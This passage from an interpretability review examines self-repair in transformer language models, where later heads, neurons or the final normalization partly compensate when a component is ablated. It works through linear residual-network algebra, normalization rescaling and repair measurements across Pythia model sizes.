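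The third main head, 10.0, was not part of the core in this experiment, and it counteracted the other two. Rushing and Nanda had similarly found that backup heads can act outside their usual role. On ordinary text, these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also started copying names on this task when the researchers fed them the residual stream that the main heads normally read. "Main" and "backup" seem to describe what a head does on a certain kind of sentence, with particular other heads present.

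### Switched on or released

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an existing opposition, and that nothing switches on. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes backups as dormant components that an ablation activates. The two accounts can't both be right about the same head, but they disagree less than their wording suggests.

The test is what happens when one removes only part of the signal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* includes this experiment. The researchers reduced the output of the three main heads in steps of a quarter and measured how much the margin fell when they also ablated a backup head:

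| Share of the main heads' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of ablating one backup head | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| Size of the backup heads' output (intact = 1) | 1.000 | 1.038 | 1.077 | 1.114 | 1.150 |

The performance loss grows by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step, with no threshold for the backups to turn on. This fits the proportional rule f = u − x rather than the switch, at least for the average of the eight heads. The average could still hide separate switches that turn on at different points.

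Even the dormant backup in the proof behaves this way. The proof uses a toy model whose output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 when the main part is present and 0 when it is gone, and b is the backup, equal to 1. While q is 1, removing b changes nothing. Once q is 0, b supplies the whole output. If q falls gradually, the backup contributes 1 − q, a straight line with own = 1 and γ = −1. In the terms of the dose law, a perfectly dormant backup is a counterweight whose intercept and slope cancel in the intact model. The Mistral neuron in the table above fits this description almost exactly.

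The law also covers backup heads, but for them "opposition" loses part of its meaning. A negative slope means that a component contributes more when the core's signal is weaker, not that it was working against the right answer. The Qwen neuron in the first row and head 10.7 did work against it, but the eight backup heads together added 0.57 to the right name's margin while the main heads were intact. It is more accurate to say that the main heads normally hold the backup heads back, and that when the main heads are removed, the backup heads do more of the same work and gradually take over part of the job.

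The term "standing" could also describe the response of a component with a sharp threshold, since a trained network's weights fix all its responses before the ablation. The evidence against such switches is the shape of the response between the intact model and full removal, which the studies measured only for selected directions on the true-or-false task and a few heads in GPT-2 Small. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out a component that has no slope in the intact model but turns on under ablation.

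The conditional score finds heads that matter more once a given set of heads is missing, but it uses only the two end points, so it can't distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one. The dose law describes the change between those end points, but a dose can be defined only for a pair of inputs with opposite answers.

That requirement limits how far the law can explain Rushing and Nanda's results. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the noise in earlier studies comes from uncontrolled doses, since replacing a component's output with its value on a random text can leave the signal intact on one draw and reverse it on the next. This is plausible for true-or-false statements, where the replacement comes from either a true or a false one. Tokens in ordinary text have no such counterpart, and none of these four studies measured doses on ordinary text.

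## Does the residual architecture by itself produce self-repair?

Researchers have found self-repair in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Chinchilla models, all of which have residual connections. Lad and colleagues suspect that these connections are part of the cause. They suggest that the connections let training form many shallow sub-networks, so a model doesn't depend heavily on any one path. They cite self-repair as support because it seems to show that parallel paths exist.

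The residual stream also keeps the information later layers would need to make a repair. An attention head copies information out of the stream without removing it, so later heads can still use that information after the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda imagine an early component writing a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so, and probably writes a signal that the job is done. If that head is ablated, the first signal stays in the stream, and a later head can act on it.

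Rushing and Nanda found heads that behave as if they read such a "done" signal. They added a head's own output back into the stream it reads, then measured the head's direct effect again. For one head in GPT-2-Medium, the direct effect fell further as they added more of the output. They call such heads self-repressing.

This is a good argument that residual connections make self-repair possible, but a later layer's weights determine what it does when something is missing from the stream. The association across models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the usual formula cannot show self-repair between the layers of a plain network, however redundant they are. Only the last layer of a plain network has a direct effect on the logits, and no layer comes after it to respond.

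### A linear residual network

When all of a network's layers are linear, we can calculate exactly what the residual connections contribute. The derivation below is not from the published studies, but it uses only the path algebra and is easy to check by hand.

Let layer j add A_j times the stream it reads, and let o be the output of layer i. Deleting layer i takes o out of the stream. Each later layer then multiplies the missing part by (I + A_j), so the final stream changes by

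−(I + A_n) … (I + A_i₊₁) o

If no later layer responded, the final stream would change by −o. Self-repair is the difference between the two:

self-repair = o − (I + A_n) … (I + A_i₊₁) o

(For a logit, one multiplies every term by the unembedding.) The residual connections supply the I in each bracket, and the I's alone produce no self-repair, so any repair must come from the weights A_j of the later layers.

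Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1. Layer 1 adds 0.5, and layer 2 adds c times what it reads. The intact output is 1.5 + 1.5c, and deleting layer 1 leaves 1 + c. The output falls by 0.5 + 0.5c, when the direct effect alone would predict 0.5, so self-repair is −0.5c:

| c | Intact output | Output without layer 1 | Fall | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
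| −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| +0.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

All four networks have the same residual connections and the same four paths. One repairs 40% of the damage, one repairs all of it, one repairs none, and one adds 40% to it. If the later weights are random and independent with mean zero, the product of the brackets averages to I, and self-repair averages to zero. A linear residual network repairs itself consistently only if training makes its later layers oppose earlier ones.

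The four paths contribute 1, 0.5, c and 0.5c. Deleting layer 1 removes the second and fourth and leaves the other two unchanged. Self-repair here is −0.5c, the negative of the contribution from the path through both layers. In a longer network, it is the negative of the summed contributions from all paths that go through the deleted layer and at least one later layer. The surviving paths therefore don't compensate for the deletion. The output drops by less than expected only because some of the removed paths had been subtracting from it.

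If paths depended little on one another, as the ensemble view holds, the paths through several layers would contribute little of their own. Deleting a layer would remove about its direct effect, and performance would decline gradually with each deletion, without compensation. The ensemble view can therefore explain why a network survives a deletion, but it gives no reason to expect later layers to compensate for it.

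With c = −1, repair is complete only because layer 2 erases everything, so it is useless. A stream with two numbers allows more useful repair. Let the first number hold the input u and the second hold the answer, which starts at zero. Layer 1 adds u to the answer. Layer 2 then adds the first number minus the second to the answer. In the intact network, layer 2 adds u − u = 0. Without layer 1, it adds u − 0 = u, so the answer is u either way. A linear residual network can therefore contain a perfect dormant backup, but only if layer 2 has these particular weights.

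### What happens when two layers go at once

The same reasoning shows what it means when two deletions together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Deleting layer i removes all the paths through i, and deleting layer j removes all the paths through j. Adding the two losses counts the paths through both layers twice, although the network can lose them only once. Measuring damage as the intact output minus the damaged one,

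damage from both − damage from i − damage from j = −(sum of paths through both)

In the one-number network with c = −0.4, deleting layer 1 lowers the output by 0.3, from 0.9 to 0.6. Deleting layer 2 raises it by 0.6, to 1.5, and deleting both raises it by 0.1, to 1. Counting rises as negative drops, the excess is the drop from deleting both minus the sum of the separate drops, −0.1 − (0.3 − 0.6) = 0.2, and the path through both layers does contribute −0.2. In the two-number network, deleting either layer alone leaves the output unchanged, and deleting both lowers it by u.

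With c = +0.4, deleting each layer separately does damage of 0.7 and 0.6, and deleting both does 1.1, which is less than the sum. When two layers build on each other, each is less useful alone, so deleting the second does less damage once the first is gone. The reverse holds for layers that overlap or oppose each other, and residual connections allow both cases.

The measurements in *Conditional Co-Ablation* allow a rough test of this reading in GPT-2 Small. On the name-completion task, ablating the three main heads lowers the margin by 0.28, ablating the eight backup heads lowers it by 0.30, and ablating both groups together lowers it by 1.30. The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 0.72. If the heads behaved linearly, the paths through both groups would be lowering the margin by that amount in the intact model. Removing the main heads and holding the backups at their intact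 outputs, so that they can't respond, should then lower the margin by about a further 0.72. (The prediction could be slightly off in either direction, because two of the backups come before one of the main heads, and paths in that order don't count.) The measured drop was 0.57, with a spread of 0.09 across sets of prompts. That is fairly close for a calculation that ignores everything nonlinear about attention.

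*Conditional Co-Ablation* also proves a version of the identity that holds for any network, using the same Möbius decomposition that Yan and colleagues applied to image networks. When the main heads are removed, the change in another head's importance exactly equals the sum of its interactions with them, of every order. In a linear network, each interaction is a sum of paths with a plus or minus sign, but in a nonlinear network the interactions no longer correspond to paths.

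In image networks too, removing several blocks together can do much more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied a network that mixes attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan the image patches in order and keep a running state. Removing one block at a time lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average. Removing all the blocks of one type lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing those blocks individually.

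Accuracy exaggerates this kind of excess because it falls only once the margin is used up. Kousar and Zia also ran a control for each ablation that disturbed the stream by the same amount in the same place, but with the channels shuffled so that the disturbance was unrelated to what the block computed. The shuffled disturbances compounded much less, so the blocks of one type probably do overlap in what they compute. For single blocks, though, the shuffled disturbance did nearly as much harm as the real ablation. The network therefore seems to tolerate losing one block mostly because it tolerates any disturbance of that size, which doesn't require other blocks to compensate.

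### What nonlinear layers add

A linear network can compute only one of McGrath and colleagues' two toy functions. Here x is the early component's contribution, normally equal to u, and f is the later component's response. Erasure, f = −x, is linear and is the case c = −1 above. The switch, which adds u only when x differs from u, needs a nonlinear layer. The proportional rule, f = u − x, is not one of their functions, but it is linear and gives the same output as the switch after a full ablation. Layer 2 of the two-number network follows this rule.

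A layer with a threshold can come close to a switch. Suppose u is 1 and the later layer adds 2 × max(0, 0.5 − x), so it stays silent until x drops below 0.5. The table compares it with the proportional rule as a researcher removes more and more of x:

| Share of x removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with the proportional rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with the threshold | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

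Full removal leaves the output at 1 in both cases. With the threshold, the network gets worse before it recovers, and a small disturbance does not reveal that it can recover. In a linear network, the response to a small disturbance exactly predicts the response to full deletion. The studies that removed signals in steps mostly found smooth, nearly linear responses over the range they tested, so the linear network may describe the components they studied better than one would expect.

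Nonlinear layers make self-repair depend even more on what the model has learned and on the input, so the same weights can repair a loss on one text and not on another. In a linear network, a head that always wrote along one direction would have the same share of its direct effect repaired on every token. The shares Rushing and Nanda measured for single heads varied enormously. Some of that variation could come from heads writing in many directions, but later layers also behave differently on different tokens, because attention patterns and active neurons change with the text.

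### Repair by the final normalization

The final normalization can produce some self-repair even if no later head or neuron responds to the ablation. If an ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, the normalization divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything left in the stream.

Rushing and Nanda work this out for a head in the last layer of a model that runs its attention heads and MLP in parallel, so that nothing comes after the head except the normalization. Let S be the divisor in the intact run and S′ the divisor after the ablation. The new logit is the old one plus the change in direct effect, all multiplied by S/S′, so

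change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Subtracting the change in direct effect gives the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + change in direct effect)

Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so that S/S′ = 1.02. Self-repair is then 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, or 38% of the direct effect. Such a small change in the divisor matters because it rescales the whole remaining logit, which is usually far larger than one head's contribution.

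S usually exceeds S′ because a head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially on tokens where the head has a large direct effect and other components are probably promoting the same word. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.2 between them. The full stream then has length √105. Zero ablation reduces the length to 10, so S/S′ is 1.025. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with an unrelated one of length 1, which reduces the length to √101 and gives a ratio of 1.020. If the head's output were at right angles to the rest, zero ablation would still give a ratio of 1.005, but resampling would not change the length on average.

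This ordering matches what Rushing and Nanda found for a head in the last layer of Pythia 160M. Among the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank on 100% under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been promoting that token. Only the normalization could have caused this, since no other component comes after the head.

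For small changes, the formula implies that normalization restores a fraction of a component's direct effect roughly equal to the component's share of the stream's squared length divided by its share of the logit. For a head with 2% of the squared length and 5% of the logit, that is about 40%. Normalization restores very little for a component that writes a short vector aimed precisely at the right token. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls the effect a "zero-sum dynamic", because enlarging one component makes the normalization scale down all of them. Ordinary gradients include this compensation and so understate how much a component matters. The paper's method treats the divisor as a constant when computing gradients.

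Normalization is the closest the architecture comes to producing self-repair by itself. The effect comes from normalizing a sum, so residual connections alone would not cause it. Whether it reduces or adds to the damage depends on the weights. Ablating a head whose output points against the rest of the stream can lengthen the stream, which makes normalization shrink the remaining outputs and adds to the damage.

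### Why the estimates of its size differ

To estimate how much self-repair comes from normalization, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLPs, and attributed the remaining self-repair to the divisor. For each token, they divided this remainder by the head's direct effect and capped the ratio between 0 and 100%, then averaged over tokens. The average was around 30% in many layers of most models.

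They offer this figure as a rough indication, because without the cap the ratios were too extreme to average. With the cap, an average of 30% could mean either that normalization restores about 30% of the direct effect on a typical token, or that it restores more than the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and almost nothing on the others. They also sometimes describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a model repairs 60% of a head's direct effect and normalization restores 30% of the direct effect, normalization supplies half of the repair.

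Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the effect to normalization in the cases they audited, which covered one opposing neuron in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The share was at most 0.6% at doses within the range of natural activations. In half of the cases, the change in the normalization divisor pushed the neuron's contribution in the opposite direction from the change they observed.

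These results don't contradict the 30% figure, for two reasons. First, they measure something much narrower. Ahmad and colleagues asked how much of the change in one neuron's contribution the divisor explains, so they multiplied the change in the divisor by that contribution alone. On true statements, the Qwen neuron contributed −2.86 in the intact model and rose by 5.79 when they pushed the core's signal well past reversal. Rescaling would account for 0.06 of that rise, or about 1%. Rushing and Nanda multiplied the change in the divisor by the entire logit, which includes the contributions of every other component.

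The second reason is that Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, so there was no particular reason for the residual stream to get shorter. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen it got longer, and the normalization then scaled everything down. Ahmad and colleagues say the audit does not carry over to deletions, for which they recommend holding the divisor fixed.

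*Conditional Co-Ablation* did this for every normalization layer in GPT-2 Small, and the known backup heads kept 81% of their growth. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to clearly negative, and the method separated the backups from the other heads better, with a score of 0.983 instead of 0.941. Normalization had evidently been making many unrelated heads look slightly more important. The 19% that the backups lost is again a share of a different quantity, how much more the output changes when one ablates a backup.

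Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the total repair comes from normalization. In the name-completion task, they removed the heads that retrieve the right name from the sentence and split the repair exactly into three parts: weaker suppression by heads that oppose the predicted name, the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and normalization. With ten heads removed, GPT-2 XL recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other components, and about 0.14 from normalization. When they removed more than about 140 heads, normalization slightly increased the damage.

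Normalization's share of about 14% may be low partly because the task measures the margin between two names. The divisor rescales only that margin, which was about 4.5 logits here and shrank as more heads were removed, while the full logit of the right token can be much larger. In all the estimates, normalization contributes something after a deletion, but its share depends on the denominator used to calculate it, and it leaves most of the backup behaviour in these experiments unexplained.

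### The same connections with and without repair

If residual connections were enough to produce self-repair, models with the same kind of connections should repair similar damage to a similar degree. Gupta and colleagues in effect tested this with six Pythia models, which share a design and were trained on the same data in the same order. When damage removed 0.5 logits of direct effect from each model, the 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 logits, leaving its margin slightly higher than before. The 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12.

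They repeated the comparison on 2,000 new prompts with larger damage. In the last column, they also prevented the main responding heads and the suppression heads from changing their output at the position where the model gives its answer:

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in margin | Share repaired | Fall with responses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
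| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

Repair was complete in the three smaller models, a little under half in the 2.8B model and about a third in the two largest. The number of paths can't explain this, since the 12B model has 36 layers to the 410M model's 24, and therefore more paths, which should if anything make it more robust.

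Most of the difference comes from what the models had learned to do before any damage. In the 410M model, the suppression heads lower the margin by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of its size, so there is a lot of suppression to release. In the 12B model, they lower it by only 0.2. Gupta and colleagues also decoded the margin from the residual stream after each layer. In the four smaller models, it rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. They propose that small models overshoot and rely on suppression to correct this, while large models form the answer more accurately and need less correction. During training, suppression and overshoot broadly rose and fell together, which fits the proposal but doesn't show whether one causes the other.

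The larger models still have protective responses. Holding the main responding heads fixed in the 12B model raised the damage by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the heads outside the damaged and suppression groups was only 0.07. Other heads may be moving the opposite way and cancelling most of the benefit, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. In the 2.8B model, with both groups held fixed, the margin fell by twice the direct effect removed, so the rest of the network was making the damage worse, as happens in the linear network when c > 0.

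The evidence covers only one task with template sentences. Models of different sizes also differ in stream width and number of heads, so the comparison can't identify which difference matters. Even so, the evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the residual connections determine how much repair occurs.

Comparisons within a single model lead to the same conclusion. Two heads in the same layer write to the same stream, and their outputs pass through the same later layers. If a model repairs the loss of one and not the other, the difference must come from what they write and how later weights respond to it. Rushing and Nanda found wide differences between heads in the same layer. They also found both self-reinforcing heads, whose direct effect grows when they read more of their own output, and self-repressing heads. The same architecture therefore contains heads with positive and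 negative values of c.

Rushing and Nanda's impression that models don't repair induction heads, or heads that attend to the previous token, supports the same conclusion. They suggest that the tasks these heads do may be so basic that the model always relies on certain heads for them, or too complicated for several layers to attempt in turn. This is the weakest evidence here, because they did not measure it systematically. The copying experiments in *Conditional Co-Ablation* also weaken it, because they suggest that several models have some spare capacity for induction.

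### Other causes of self-repair

Dropout could lead a model to develop backups, but the Chinchilla results show that self-repair can occur without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may sometimes break components during training, which would favor backups in much the same way, but they have not tested this.

Iterative refinement is a more general explanation, since a missing contribution leaves later layers a larger gap to close. In the linear network, this corresponds to a negative c. Ten later layers that each close 10% of the remaining gap would restore 65% of the missing contribution.

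Later layers would also have a negative response if they suppressed overconfident predictions, as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 Small. Refinement and suppression can therefore produce the same amount of repair after a deletion. They differ in the intact model, where a refining layer should on average move the prediction towards the right token, while a suppressing head lowers the leading token's logit even when that token is right.
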